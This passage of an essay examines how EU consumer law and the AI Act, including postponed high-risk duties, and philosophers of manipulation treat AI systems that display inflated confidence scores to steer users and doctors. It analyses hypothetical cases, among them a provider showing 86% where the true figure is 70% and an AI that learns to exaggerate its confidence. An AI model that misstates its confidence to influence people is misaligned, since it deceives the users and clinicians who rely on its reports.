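Consumer law has a lower threshold. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority only has to show that a misleading practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction. It doesn't have to show significant harm. The AI Act leaves that directive in force, so a company could comply with Article 5(1)(a) and still break the law by selling advice with a false score beside it. The well-meaning designer could do the same if she sells her app.

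The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal dated 11 November, would repeal the directive and replace it with a regulation. The Commission says the old rules predate personalisation and subscription-based digital services.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act also regulates systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI for credit scoring, for assessing risk in health and life insurance, and for some uses in employment and education, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. An app that advises people on used cars probably isn't high-risk, but the hospital's AI could be.

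Articles 13 to 15 contain the duties most relevant to a confidence score. Article 13 covers information for "deployers", such as the hospital, and Article 15 covers accuracy. Together they require the provider to tell the hospital how accurate the system is. Article 14 covers human oversight, which includes helping the people who oversee the system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

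A provider might try to satisfy the duty to inform by printing 70% in the instructions and displaying 86% on the screen. The true figure would then reach the hospital's managers but not its doctors. The duty on automation bias is a bigger obstacle. It is hard to see how a provider could help doctors guard against relying on the AI too much while secretly raising the score to make them rely on it more. The provider could argue that its doctors rely on the AI too little, but it would need to show this for the doctors who actually use the system.

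These duties don't yet apply. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas that Annex III of the Act lists, such as employment and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because of the product legislation in Annex I, which covers medical devices.

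Even then, a system already on the market will have to comply only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a new confidence formula counts as a significant change is open to argument, because the formula may be one line of code but can alter how often doctors follow the system's advice.

Makers of medical devices also don't know yet whether all of these duties will apply to them. The amendment allows the Commission to limit some of the duties where product legislation already gives equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify when those limits apply. The postponement doesn't affect Article 5, so the hospital's provider must already comply with the ban on manipulation.

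### Harm in law and in philosophy

Hausman and Welch's hidden toothbrushing message shows how their test differs from the legal one. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include text that an AI system flashes on a video too quickly for viewers to notice. An AI system that flashed "Brush your teeth!" this way during evening programmes would be using a subliminal technique, but the ban wouldn't apply because encouraging people to brush their teeth doesn't cause significant harm. Hausman and Welch still object to the message because it takes away some of the viewer's control over his own thinking.

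The Commission gives protecting individual autonomy and well-being as reasons for the ban, and the legal test reflects the concern for autonomy by requiring impaired decision-making. But the test also requires significant harm, which excludes cases in which people lose only autonomy. One practical argument for this limit is that breaking the bans carries the Act's highest fines, which is why the Commission says authorities should read the bans narrowly. Another is that an authority can measure a lost €5,000 more easily than lost control over one's deliberation. These arguments concern when to fine a company, so they give a designer no reason to think that an influence is acceptable because it is legal.

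The law is stricter than Noggle about intention. If an AI learned to exaggerate its confidence even though its makers tried to prevent it, Noggle wouldn't call them manipulators, because they didn't mean to mislead anyone. Under Article 5(1)(a), the effect alone can be enough to break the ban, though the makers' precautions would count in their favour.

Openness also has a different role in the law than it does for Bovens, who requires that a watchful person be able to recognise each nudge. The Commission recommends disclosure as one way to reduce the risk of breaking the law, but it doesn't treat secrecy as necessary for every offence. It warns that some deceptive techniques may distort people's behaviour even with a notice. A formula on a help page would therefore be useful evidence for the car app's designer, but it wouldn't settle the case if E never opened the page.

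The difference over harm matters most for H when the false score leads her to a good decision. Suppose she follows the 86%, avoids a car with a failing gearbox, and later learns that somebody raised the number to influence her. Her decision caused her no harm, so Article 5(1)(a) gives an authority no ground to act on her case alone. She could still reasonably complain that the designer had no right to decide what she should believe.
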